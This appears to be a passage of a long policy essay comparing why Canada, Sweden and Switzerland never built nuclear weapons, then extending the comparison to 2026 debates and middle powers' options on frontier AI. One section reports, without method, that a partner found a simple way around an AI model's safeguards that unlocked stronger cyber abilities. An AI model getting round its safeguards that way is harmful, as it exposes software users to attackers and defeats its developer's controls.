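Countries might also hold back because others refuse to sell them the materials or make the materials too expensive. This explanation gained support after India's test in 1974, when exporting countries began to coordinate their rules. Robichaud, in Asterisk, lists international controls, security guarantees and the threat of sanctions or force as causes of restraint that reinforce one another. Most of the controls and pressure he describes date from after 1974. By then Sweden had closed its plutonium laboratory, Switzerland had signed the NPT and Canada had gone almost thirty years without building a bomb. If suppliers influenced any of the three, they did so earlier and less formally.

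American influence was strongest in Sweden. According to the review in Connections, Jonter's central argument is that the United States gained leverage over Sweden's bomb program because Sweden had tied it to civilian nuclear energy. Sweden lost the plutonium it could have made at the Marviken reactor because American fuel was cheap, which supports his argument.

Supplier pressure worked on Sweden because the political will to build a bomb was already weak. A government willing to decide openly on one could still have built a reactor for weapons alone.

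Narang argues against explanations based on supply in general, saying that leaders first choose a political strategy and then look for technology to suit it, and that foreign supply and scientific skill have rarely been serious constraints. Paul also doubts that controlling supply is the right approach. The Swedish case partly supports Narang, since FOA's research was going fairly well when the government stopped funding the nuclear option.

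His account of Switzerland is less reliable. He writes that it "stood on the precipice of developing nuclear weapons", yet the country could neither enrich uranium nor separate plutonium. This was mainly because the Swiss government itself had blocked approaches abroad and withheld the money, rather than because of foreign refusals.

Supplier pressure hardly applies to Canada. The country relied on American materials at Chalk River in the 1940s, but by the early 1960s it was selling plutonium to the United States.

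Canada is also the best case against the opposite theory, that a country able to build the bomb will eventually do so. Sisto discusses a version by the political scientist Stephen Meyer, who called it the technological imperative. Sisto points out that Canada had resisted any such imperative for more than half a century.

### Norms, identity and the date of the treaty

A third possibility is that governments build or renounce nuclear weapons because of what they think a respectable modern state does. Sagan compares the weapons to national airlines such as Air Malawi and Royal Nepal Airlines, which governments founded because they believed a modern state must have an airline, whatever the cost. He adds that such beliefs usually spread with the help of powerful states. Opposition to the slave trade became an international norm only after the British navy began to enforce it, and the norm against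 acquiring nuclear weapons needed the backing of the strongest states.

In the 1950s the norm, if there was one, favoured the bomb. Early Swiss planners assumed that every state would eventually have nuclear weapons, and the foreign ministry's lawyer saw no legal difference between them and other modern arms. Sweden's 1968 defence bill rejected nuclear weapons but left room to reconsider if they became normal equipment for small states. Its drafters clearly thought other countries' choices mattered.

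Identity explains the restraint less reliably. Swedlund wanted the bomb in 1954 to defend Swedish non-alignment, and Swiss officers wanted it to protect neutrality. By 1969 the Swedes were telling the Swiss that neutral countries had a duty to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the law of neutrality had not changed. Because people equally committed to neutrality drew opposite conclusions from it, that commitment alone cannot explain why Sweden and Switzerland gave up the bomb.

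Maria Rost Rublee's book *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), which includes Sweden among its cases, uses social psychology to make this kind of explanation more precise. She distinguishes governments that are persuaded they are better off without the bomb, governments that still see its attractions but conform to avoid disapproval, and governments that follow the lead of a country they admire. Erlander's private remarks to Undén suggest that he was persuaded. The Swiss signature in 1969 looks more like conformity, because Spühler worried about what other countries would think.

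The NPT formalized the norm, but it came too late to explain any of the three decisions. Canada had set its course by 1946, 22 years before the treaty opened for signature. Erlander had doubts by 1957 and opposed the bomb by 1961. The Swiss cabinet refused the army its research money in 1964, and Sweden decided against the bomb in 1966. Sisto notes that the treaty's effects came too late to explain Canada's choice fully. Narang argues that Sweden's 1966 decision probably made it possible for the country to join the treaty.

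The prospect of a treaty can matter before the treaty exists, and there is good evidence that it did in Sweden. When Erlander persuaded his party to wait in 1956, one of his two reasons was that disarmament talks were under way. Even the officers and scientists who recommended 100 weapons in 1962 did so on condition that the world failed to agree on a ban. Supporters and opponents could both accept delay because both could imagine an agreement settling the matter for them.

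The negotiations also gave the bomb's opponents work inside the government. Sagan points out that the treaty created groups of officials in foreign and defence ministries whose careers depended on it. In Sweden such a group formed before the treaty, in Myrdal's delegation to the disarmament talks in Geneva. Narang concedes that the debate over the coming treaty may have strengthened the bomb's Swedish opponents. It probably did, but only from about 1962. In 1956 nobody had drafted a non-proliferation treaty, and Erlander was pointing to superpower talks that might have produced no agreement.

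The reply is much weaker for Switzerland, where none of the ministers' recorded objections to the army's plans in 1960 and 1963 involved waiting for a treaty. Canada in 1945 had no treaty in prospect that could have tempted it to wait.

Robichaud suspects that the norm against acquiring the bomb mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure, and he ties it to the horror that followed Hiroshima. That may be right for the many countries that joined the treaty later, but it fits Ottawa in August 1945 poorly, when the minister in charge announced Canada's part in the bomb with pleasure.

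### Leaders

Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that the decision to build a bomb is so large and its results so uncertain that most leaders will never take it. The exceptions are what he calls oppositional nationalists, who see their country as locked in conflict with an outside enemy and as at least that enemy's equal. Their fear and pride override the doubts that stop other leaders. Oppositional nationalists are rare, so on this theory restraint is normal and needs no special explanation.

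Hymans's theory has some appeal for Canada, Sweden and Switzerland, because none of them had a leader who obviously matches his description of one who would seek nuclear weapons. But it is easy to call a leader moderate once we know he did not build a bomb. Erlander at first favoured a Swedish weapon, and the Swiss cabinet endorsed nuclear arms in 1958. Hymans could answer that neither took the final step, but then his theory explains only the last decision, and both countries had spent years on the earlier ones.

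Simpson (2001), in *NATO and the Bomb*, draws on previously classified documents to argue that the underlying convictions of Canadian leaders shaped their defence policy. This explains Canada's policy on American warheads well, because it changed with the prime minister. Diefenbaker delayed, Pearson accepted the warheads and Trudeau began to send them back. But all three chose not to build a Canadian bomb, as Mackenzie King had before them, and it is hard to attribute that shared choice to their convictions, which differed.

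Switzerland has no single leader to study, because seven ministers decide together. Individuals such as Petitpierre and Celio still mattered, but the army was refused under three different foreign ministers, which suggests that the refusals did not depend on any one opponent.

An individual leader mattered most in Sweden. Jonter finds it hard to imagine that the country would have reversed its plans without Prime Minister Erlander's skilful management. He also points to rising public opposition, the conflict between cheap civilian power and freedom of action, and American pressure. In *Explaining Nuclear Forbearance*, a Wilson Center summary of a talk, he complained that earlier attempts at an overall explanation had relied heavily on published works in English. He therefore compared the theories with declassified files. The review of his book in Connections reports his conclusion that no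 theory of non-proliferation is sufficient alone.

Jonter knows the Swedish record better than any of the theorists, and the causes he identifies did work together. But an account that uses four causes to explain one country's decision is hard to disprove, and he does not try to say which of them was unnecessary. The dates suggest that opposition inside the Social Democratic party mattered first, and American pressure and public opinion later. Even if the Americans had never lowered the price of their fuel, a Swedish government would still have needed a majority in parliament to build a bomb, and after 1959 it had little chance of getting one.

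### Hedging

Narang studies how countries pursue nuclear weapons, while most earlier scholars studied why. He counts 29 countries that have explored or sought them since 1940. Nineteen actively pursued the bomb, and ten of those got it. The remaining ten countries only hedged. Narang does not consider them failures, because they were still deciding whether to pursue the bomb.

Narang divides hedgers by what they are waiting for. Insurance hedgers, such as West Germany and Japan, have a powerful protector and keep the option of building weapons in case it abandons them. Hard hedgers face a severe threat without such an ally, and disagreement at home holds them back. An Arms Control Association review describes their position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". Narang places Sweden in this group from 1945 to 1966 and Switzerland from 1945 to 1969, and an NDU Press review (2024)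 calls the two countries his prime examples.

The theory describes Sweden well. Freedom of action was effectively a policy of hedging, and it clearly ended in 1966. Narang also claims that Sweden was much closer to a weapon than most people appreciate, based partly on reports that its scientists were still doing small plutonium experiments in 1972. This claim is doubtful because Sweden never built a plant to separate plutonium. He also dates Sweden's ratification of the NPT to 1972, but it happened in 1970.

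Domestic disagreement explains Switzerland's restraint less neatly, because the disagreement was mostly among seven ministers, while the government's public position and both popular votes favoured keeping the option. The date when Switzerland gave up the option is also debatable. The cabinet denied the project adequate funding in 1964, Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the committee charged with keeping the country a threshold state lasted until 1988.

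Canada is not among the 29 countries because Narang studies countries that looked into having a bomb, and Canada apparently never did. The omission is reasonable, but it means his theory does not cover the one country of the three that had the means to build a bomb and made no use of them. Hedging explains how Sweden and Switzerland could stay undecided for so long, but not why a country would not want to keep the option.

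| Explanation | Canada | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and alliances | Fits. No nuclear enemy before 1949, and a written alliance from then on | Partly. No alliance, and belief in American protection came after the first doubts | Partly. No alliance, but no standing quarrel with a neighbour |
| Domestic politics | No group pressed for a bomb | Fits. Parties split in the 1950s, and most of the public was opposed by 1965 | Popular opposition does not fit. A divided cabinet does |
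| Supplier pressure | Does not fit. Canada exported plutonium | Fits from about 1960, too late for the first doubts | Weak. The government itself blocked approaches abroad |
| Norms and identity | Little sign of them in 1945 | Hope of disarmament helped Sweden wait from 1956 | Explains the signature of 1969 better than the refusals of 1960 and 1964 |
| Leaders | Convictions changed, and the result did not | Fits. Erlander managed the delay and changed his mind | Several ministers, no single leader |
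| Hedging | Does not apply | Fits, 1945–1966 | Fits loosely, and the end date is disputed |

### Three cases with the same outcome

Each explanation fits at least one country fairly well, but none fits all three. This is partly because the countries were chosen for not building a bomb, so anything they had in common will look like a cause. All three were rich, industrial and democratic, but so were Britain and France, which did build one.

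The comparison can still show that some conditions are not necessary for restraint. Sweden and Switzerland held back without a formal ally, Switzerland without popular opposition to nuclear weapons, and Canada without pressure from suppliers. All three made their main choices before the NPT existed.

Comparing only countries that held back cannot show that any of these factors was enough to produce restraint, or even that it made a difference where it was present. American fuel prices may have been decisive in Sweden but irrelevant elsewhere. The three countries may also have held back for different reasons, in which case looking for a common factor is a mistake. Narang's list avoids part of the problem by including countries that got the bomb, and Paul compares his cases of restraint with India, Pakistan and Israel.

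Britain and France are the closest contrasts, with similar scientific and industrial means but larger economies. Sagan gives the usual security explanation for both, that the Soviet threat was growing and the American guarantee was fading. This explanation does not fit the timing of Britain's program. By 1943 Churchill already wanted a British bomb, and Narang dates the all-out effort from 1945 to 1952, several years before Soviet forces could seriously threaten American cities and so weaken the guarantee.

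France was in the same alliance as Canada and under the same nuclear umbrella, so by Narang's theory it should have remained an insurance hedger. Instead it made a determined effort to build a bomb from 1954 and tested one in 1960. Narang counts this among the six cases, out of 46, that do not fit his theory. He attributes it to French memories of the German occupation, and to the defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954 and the Suez crisis of 1956, which convinced the French not to rely on the Americans. Canada had no such experience, and it was next door to its protector. The comparison suggests that an alliance restrains a country only if its leaders trust the alliance to protect them.

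Belief may not fully explain the difference. Britain and France had been great powers and meant to remain so, which fits Healey's view that they wanted the prestige. Canada, Sweden and Switzerland had no such status to keep, and neither did West Germany after 1945. West Germany lay much closer to Soviet forces than France did and had at least as much reason to worry about the American promise, but it never built a bomb. Narang finds that it used its ability to build one to get stronger commitments from Washington.

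## Canada, Sweden and Switzerland, 2012–2026: doubts about American protection reopen the question

Switzerland and Sweden still had separated plutonium in storage when the Swiss committee on nuclear weapons dissolved in 1988. They later sent it to the United States.

Sweden went first, and in March 2012 it and the United States announced that more than three kilograms of plutonium had left the country, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2012). The work had taken three years, partly because the Swedes needed a new laboratory to stabilise and pack the plutonium. Most of it came from fuel used in Ågesta, the heavy-water reactor that Swedish weapons planners had once counted on, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Sweden to export plutonium to the United States* (2012). A plant at Mol in Belgium separated it in 1969. By then the Swedish government had refused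 to pay for keeping the bomb option open, so the plutonium was probably not a remnant of FOA's weapons research. The 3.3 kilograms were also less than half of what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

Switzerland had about six times as much, some 20 kilograms, which it shipped to the United States early in 2016. NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, then declared Switzerland free of separated plutonium in *United States Collaborates with Switzerland to Remove Last Remaining Separated Plutonium*. The Swiss government confirmed the transfer in *President Schneider-Ammann to represent Switzerland at Nuclear Security Summit in Washington* (2016). The plutonium came from fuel rods of Diorit, the research reactor at Würenlingen, and had been stored since the 1960s, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States brings plutonium from Germany, Switzerland,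 and Japan* (2016).

The Swiss cabinet told parliament that the plutonium was for developing new reactor fuel. It was below weapons grade, and making bombs from it would have taken a "massive technical effort", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss plutonium never meant for bomb making*. The IAEA's figure of eight kilograms per bomb also applies to plutonium below weapons grade, so by that measure Switzerland held enough for two bombs. The planners' talk of a "threshold state" was so a little more realistic than their budget suggested, although the plutonium was under international inspection.

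Both shipments went to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where Canada had sent its used fuel half a century earlier. In July 2026 Savannah River Nuclear Solutions' *SRNS Today* (2026) reported that the site had finished "downblending" the Swiss plutonium. The term is misleading. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Savannah River Site completes "downblending" of Swiss plutonium* (2026) explains that the operators mixed the plutonium with another material that makes it harder to extract, but did not change the plutonium itself.

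Neither country lost much ability to build a bomb, since neither had a plant to separate more plutonium. Giving the material to Washington was ordinary cooperation between friendly governments. By 2026 Swedes and Canadians were publicly asking whether they could still rely on the United States to defend them.

### Eyre and the Canadian government's reply

In January 2026 President Trump pressed Denmark, a NATO ally, to give up Greenland. He later backed down, but he had also threatened not to defend allies that spent too little on their armed forces. On 2 February Wayne Eyre, a former chief of the Canadian defence staff, spoke about Canadian sovereignty in Ottawa. According to Global News' *Canada has no nuclear weapons. After Trump's Greenland threats, should it?*, newspapers reported him as saying that Canada might never have true strategic independence without nuclear weapons, and that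 it should not rule them out but should not pursue them at the moment. Nobody appears to have broadcast the discussion, so his exact words are uncertain.

The defence minister, David McGuinty, answered the next day that Canada had "absolutely no intention" of acquiring nuclear weapons. He cited the treaties Canada had signed and its long record, and said that conventional rearmament would let Canadian forces operate independently of the United States. Yves-François Blanchet, leader of the opposition Bloc Québécois, said the government was right to dismiss the idea quickly, according to paNOW's *Ottawa remains opposed to acquiring nuclear weapons, minister says* (2026).

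Eyre's position resembles the insurance hedging that Narang found in West Germany and Japan, but hedging requires a government to take steps to keep the option open, and Eyre asked only that Canada not rule out nuclear weapons. He pointed to the country's civilian nuclear industry as a foundation. M.V. Ramana, a physicist at the University of British Columbia who wants nuclear weapons abolished, agrees that civilian and military nuclear technology cannot be separated, and sees this as a reason to worry about both.

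Two of his colleagues, Allison Macfarlane and Hugh Gusterson, listed in the Globe and Mail what a Canadian bomb would require. *Nuclear Ambitions, Nuclear Consequences*, from the university's public policy school (SPPGA), summarises their list: enrichment and reprocessing plants, secure weapons factories, a remote underground test site, and missiles able to reach Russia, China and the United States. They note that one enrichment plant in New Mexico cost US$5 billion and that cleaning up Rocky Flats, a former plutonium works in Colorado, cost more than US$7 billion.

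These comparisons probably overstate the cost. The New Mexico plant makes fuel for commercial power stations, and Rocky Flats supplied an arsenal of many thousands of warheads. Canada could also do without enrichment, because its heavy-water reactors already produce plutonium in their used fuel. It would still need a plant to separate that plutonium and research on weapon design, the two things the CIA found missing in 1963.

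The political objections are stronger. Canada would have to leave the NPT, and Macfarlane and Gusterson fear that Japan, South Korea and Germany might follow. Alexander Lanoszka, a political scientist at the University of Waterloo, sees very little reason for Canada to accept such consequences. He also expects the United States to oppose the project, and Canada would probably have to buy the means of delivering a weapon from American companies.

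That last point weakens Eyre's case most. Even without a Canadian bomb, the United States would have its own reasons to defend Canada against Russia. If Canada wanted the bomb for independence from the United States, it would need equipment that Washington could refuse to sell.

John Erath, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, added that a nuclear threat works only if a government is prepared to carry it out. He also argued that the great powers could disarm much further, because one weapon is enough to deter an adversary. Supporters of a small Canadian force could make the same claim about deterrence.

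### Sweden looks for a second protector

Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and for the first time had a written promise of protection from nuclear-armed allies. *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo*, published by the Polish research institute OSW, states that Washington had already given Sweden secret nuclear guarantees in the 1960s. Jonter, working from archives, found military cooperation but no such promise.

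The guarantee came with a reservation. Ulf Kristersson, then leader of the opposition, supported a ban on nuclear weapons in Sweden in peacetime, like those in Norway and Denmark. *Nordic Nukes*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the ban is government policy, not law, so a later government could drop it without a vote in parliament.

On 10 January 2026 the daily Dagens Nyheter published an article whose title translates as "No one wants to discuss Swedish nuclear weapons, but we must". It argued that American policy had become unpredictable and that France and Britain might elect governments less willing to protect other countries. It called for Sweden, with its nuclear expertise and arms industry, to lead a debate on deterrence in northern Europe.

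Two weeks later Kristersson, by now prime minister, told the public broadcaster SVT that Sweden was holding talks with France and Britain. He called the talks "not very precise yet", according to Breaking Defense's *Sweden weighs Franco-British nuclear weapons cooperation* (2026). He said that as long as dangerous countries had nuclear weapons, "sound democracies must also have access to nuclear weapons". Access could mean protection by an ally's weapons, and nothing else he said suggested that Sweden would build its own.

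On 27 February Sweden's prime minister visited the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle at Malmö and ruled out hosting French nuclear weapons in peacetime. He added that a war affecting Sweden would be "a completely different situation", according to AFP's *Sweden's PM rules out hosting French nuclear arms in peacetime* (2026). His defence minister, Pål Jonson, had also said that Sweden should permit nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime, but did not say whose.

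Swedish voters were more cautious. In a January poll by the company Novus, 55 per cent opposed stationing American nuclear weapons in Sweden and 41 per cent supported it. Novus also found that 68 per cent opposed a Swedish bomb and 17 per cent supported one, nearly the same as in 1965. The questions may have differed, but there is little sign that the new doubts about Washington had made Swedes want their own bomb.

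On 2 March President Macron offered European allies "forward deterrence", under which nuclear-capable French aircraft could deploy around Europe while France kept sole control of the weapons. Ten countries, including Sweden, had joined by November. From 16 to 18 November Rafale fighters from the Strategic Air Forces, which carry out France's airborne nuclear mission, flew with Swedish Gripens over northern Sweden. The Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur* calls this the first exercise under the two countries' forward-deterrence arrangement. The exercise used no nuclear weapons and was not directed at any country, according to *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026). Swedish Gripens had also taken part in NATO's nuclear exercise in October, according to *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces. Who is next?* (Defence24, 2026).

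The exercise took place after the September election but before a new government had formed. The Social Democrats won the most seats, but their leader, Magdalena Andersson, could not form a coalition. Deutschlandfunk's *Kristersson wird erneut Regierungschef in Schweden* (2026) reported on 30 November that Kristersson would return at the head of a four-party minority government with 136 of the 349 seats. Jonson remained defence minister, and his first announced trip, on 8 December, was to Paris to discuss defence cooperation (Regeringskansliet's *Försvarssamarbetet med Frankrike i fokus när försvarsminister Pål Jonson besöker Paris* (2026)).

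Kristersson's government depends on the Sweden Democrats, a right-wing populist party whose leader, Jimmie Åkesson, has said that everything should be on the table, including Swedish nuclear weapons. This gives the idea a voice in parliament for the first time since the Conservatives gave it up in the 1960s, but no party in the government has adopted it.

### Whether Sweden could still build a bomb

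In spring 2025, Wennstrom, a research fellow at the Swedish Defence University, made the fullest case for a Swedish nuclear weapon in *Why Sweden needs the bomb*. He argued that a French or British umbrella would last only until French or British voters elected a nationalist government. Sweden has uranium, old blueprints, nuclear engineers and a modern fighter, and the NPT lets a member withdraw if its supreme interests are in danger. He conceded that Sweden has no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and suggested that France and Britain could share the technology.

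This solution undermines his argument. The NPT forbids France and Britain from helping another country get nuclear weapons, so their help would still be unlawful if only Sweden withdrew. A bomb that depended on French or British technology would also expose Sweden, at least until it was finished, to the same elections that he thinks make French and British protection unreliable.

Martin Goliath, a nuclear weapons specialist at FOI, the agency that succeeded FOA, thinks it would be almost impossible for Sweden to find the resources to build nuclear weapons. He told The Times, according to a summary on the news site Haqqin, that Sweden would have to build the infrastructure for making the nuclear material. CSIS expects an independent programme to need decades of investment and a political consensus that no Nordic country has.

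An estimate of decades may be too long for a first Swedish weapon. In 1965 the Supreme Commander's staff expected to need five and a half years from a decision, using a reactor built for the purpose. But Sweden then had a research institute with twenty years of work behind it and a heavy-water reactor in operation. Today its six power reactors use enriched fuel, the newest is 40 years old, and the fuel factory at Västerås does no enrichment. Sweden now has more to build, so a programme would probably take longer than the staff estimated.

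A shared Nordic weapon would spread the cost. Jeppe Kofod, a former Danish foreign minister, has called one a "strategic necessity". CSIS thinks such talk is mainly meant as a signal, much as West Germany used its nuclear ability to get firmer American commitments. Sweden has less to signal with than West Germany, which could point to working nuclear plants.

### Switzerland and the nuclear ban treaty

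In Switzerland the dispute has been about whether to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments adopted in 2017. It bans the weapons outright, whereas the NPT lets five states keep them for the time being. No nuclear-armed state supported the new treaty, and neither did the countries that rely on their protection.

Switzerland had helped start the process that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2010 its foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey, called nuclear weapons unusable, immoral and illegal, and Swiss diplomats got a reference to their humanitarian consequences into the final document of that year's NPT conference. The Swiss became more cautious as support grew for a ban without the nuclear powers. They abstained when the United Nations voted to open negotiations, took part anyway, and voted for the final text but listed their concerns. In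 2018 the Federal Council decided not to sign for the time being, although parliament was pressing it to.

*Switzerland, Nuclear Disarmament and the Origins of the Ban Treaty* (Schepers, 2023) describes the official reasons for not joining the treaty. A 2018 government report expressed doubt that the treaty would achieve much without the nuclear powers, and concern that joining would damage military cooperation with Germany, France and Italy. It also warned that membership would remove Switzerland's option of "explicitly placing itself under a nuclear umbrella" if it were attacked.

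In the 1960s, Swiss governments opposed a ban on nuclear weapons because they wanted to keep open the possibility of building a Swiss bomb. In 2018 the government wanted to keep the option of being protected by another country's nuclear weapons, although Switzerland was neutral, had no ally, and had not been offered such protection.

Supporters of the treaty cite Switzerland's humanitarian tradition and Geneva's place in disarmament diplomacy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, some members of the Swiss People's Party, which usually opposes international treaties, began to support this one because it would obstruct closer ties with NATO. At the end of 2023 the Federal Council had not yet announced the result of a new review, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons was preparing a popular initiative to make Switzerland join. Opponents of a Swiss bomb had also used a popular initiative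 in 1962.

### Restraint that depends on an ally

Doubts about the United States were enough to revive the subject of nuclear weapons, which Swedish and Canadian politicians had avoided for decades. This supports the view that the American umbrella had helped keep the question closed. Yet neither government started a weapons programme. Sweden looked for a second protector, and Canada promised more conventional forces.

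American protection was also only one of several restraints. In his quoted remarks, McGuinty did not mention it and cited Canada's treaties and record instead. Sweden has a treaty obligation, a public opposed to nuclear weapons and no way to make fissile material. In 1955 only the last of these held it back, so if it had lost confidence in an ally then, it would have faced fewer obstacles to building a weapon than it does now.

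The events of 2026 are nevertheless a weak test of how well these restraints would hold on their own, because allies doubted a guarantee that still existed. Trump backed down over Greenland, and CSIS sees no sign that Washington means to give up its nuclear role in NATO. France lost its trust in American protection in the 1950s and built a bomb, but it did so before the NPT and with ambitions that Sweden and Canada do not share.

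Sweden's arrangement with France has the same weakness as its American one, because a single foreign president decides whether to honour it. France elects a president in 2027, and the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen leads the race, according to Dagens PS's *Sverige kan bli kärnvapenkompis med en Putin-kramare*, a Swedish article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. She has given Macron's plan vague support, but Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist on nuclear policy, expects that as president she would make it less credible to Russia and to France's allies. The article adds that when Sweden applied to join NATO, nobody in Swedish politics seriously expected Trump to return.

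## Frontier AI, 2023–2026: what the three countries could build and what they might be asked to give up

In 1965 Swedish planners thought they could have a nuclear weapon five and a half years after a decision to build one. None of the three countries is that close to frontier AI today. Canada has a company whose models are well behind the best, Switzerland has a public model that its makers never meant to rival them, and Sweden has less than either. These countries would therefore give up almost nothing by promising not to build frontier AI alone. In their proposals to middle powers, researchers and campaigners ask for other things, including money, a share in a joint programme and, in one case, the use of American models.

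### The strongest models in 2026

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. The company sells models that businesses and governments can run on their own computers. Its strongest model in August 2026 was Command A+, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into one index (*Cohere*). In November Command A+ scored 6 on that index (Artificial Analysis, *Command A+*), compared with a median of 23 for models of similar size that anyone can download. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led the index that month with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

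The score of 6 probably makes Cohere look weaker than it is. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reports that the same model scored 37 on an earlier version of the index when it was released in May, level with one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. The technology news site VentureBeat found it competitive with much larger models in mathematics but behind the newest Chinese open models in coding. Because the index has changed, we can't tell from the two scores whether Cohere has fallen further behind since May, but it was well short of the frontier both times.

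On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Ottawa would buy a stake in Cohere for up to C$1.6 billion, paid in stages, to help the company grow (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). Cohere promised to keep its headquarters in Canada and to commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there by 2030. At the same event Gomez called Cohere one of very few companies building frontier AI at a global scale (Global News, *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*).

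Cohere (2026) hopes to raise a total of up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion), partly to train "frontier-level enterprise models". Five American companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, will probably spend more than US$700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026) from Brookings, a Washington research institute. Cohere's funding round would be less than 1 per cent of that spending.

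Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, built the Apertus model with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They publish its training data and code as well as the model itself. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 218 billion for Command A+. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* claims only that the model competes with the best open models of the same size.

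Version 1.5 of Apertus, released in July 2026, can also process images and sound. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate confidential government documents without sending them to an outside company, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reported more than four million downloads but found that weaknesses on key tasks still held the model back. According to Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*, its makers wanted a base that others could adapt, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, tells disappointed users that it was not developed to compete with ChatGPT. Version 2.0 is planned for 2027.

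Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* (Uppsala University, August 2026) that Sweden "cannot build frontier models on its own", because the computing power, talent and data are concentrated in the United States and China. Europe as a whole has roughly a tenth as much AI compute in operation as the United States. As Sweden's possible contributions to a joint project, they list low-carbon electricity, researchers, and a strong technology and financing sector, but no Swedish model.

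In the 1960s Sweden lacked a few specific things, chiefly a plant to separate plutonium, and its planners could estimate how long each would take to build. A country trying to reach the AI frontier has no fixed target. A 1945 bomb would still have worked as a weapon in 1968, but a model that matched the best of 2023 would be unremarkable now. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes advanced AI as the work of two great powers alone. In another essay Leicht observes that the most ambitious middle-power projects promise only to match American capacity from a year earlier. Sweden could keep much of its nuclear knowledge during years of delay, but a country that stopped training AI models would probably fall behind within a year or so.

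### The American cut-off of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5 for the first time. Mythos 5 is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. Fable 5 is a version of the same technology with extra safeguards for public use.

Ten days later the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

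The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic called the method simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also consider the government's reason overstated, and the department's quick reversal gives the criticism some support.

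In late June the department let Anthropic release Mythos to organisations the government had approved. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future models. He reserved the right to reconsider, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

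The order lasted 18 days and covered two models from one company. It made no exception for allies, so Canadians and Swedes lost access on the same terms as the neutral Swiss. Canada had been cut off for longer in 1943, when the Americans stopped sending atomic reports to the Montreal laboratory.

Cohere gained from the episode. Its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, reported a "huge number of inbounds" from companies and governments, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Frosst said he had warned for years that a company or a country could turn off access one day. The warning was accurate in this case, though he had a commercial interest in making it because Cohere sells an alternative.

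### Four answers to the same weakness

Nobody in this debate thinks a middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but opinions differ on what middle powers should do. The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI want them to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want them to build frontier models together. Leicht wants them to import frontier AI and prepare for its effects, and Brookings wants them to build capacity in selected areas.

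| Proposal | Would the three countries build frontier models? | Would they keep using American models? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty against superintelligence | Not beyond the treaty's limits | Only under restrictions, while the United States stayed outside |
| Shared frontier programme | Yes, jointly with other states | Yes, with an alternative of their own |
| Import and prepare | No | Yes, under long-term agreements |
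| Partial capacity | No, but they could help build shared models for industry | Yes, alongside other suppliers |

### A treaty that does not wait for the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI argue that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor persuade the superpowers to stop it. This leaves them with what the two organisations call the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with a superpower and hoping it will still respect their sovereignty once it has a decisive advantage. The wager also depends on the superpower being able to control what it builds, and its allies have little influence over that. The two organisations conclude that most middle powers would be safer if they acted together to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

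Members would begin without the United States or China. They would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. They would pressure countries that refused to join a verification system, first with tighter export controls, then with targeted sanctions and embargoes, and finally with full economic isolation. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT as precedents for the trade restrictions.

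The three countries would give up little that they could build themselves. Command A+ is nowhere near superintelligence, and Frosst doubts that even human-level general AI is in prospect. The countries would lose more as customers. Joining would restrict their access to American models, as Washington did in June, and this time the restriction would last for as long as the United States stayed out. Canada would also have to threaten sanctions against its main military protector. Cohere would be in a difficult position because the American chip maker Nvidia is one of its investors.

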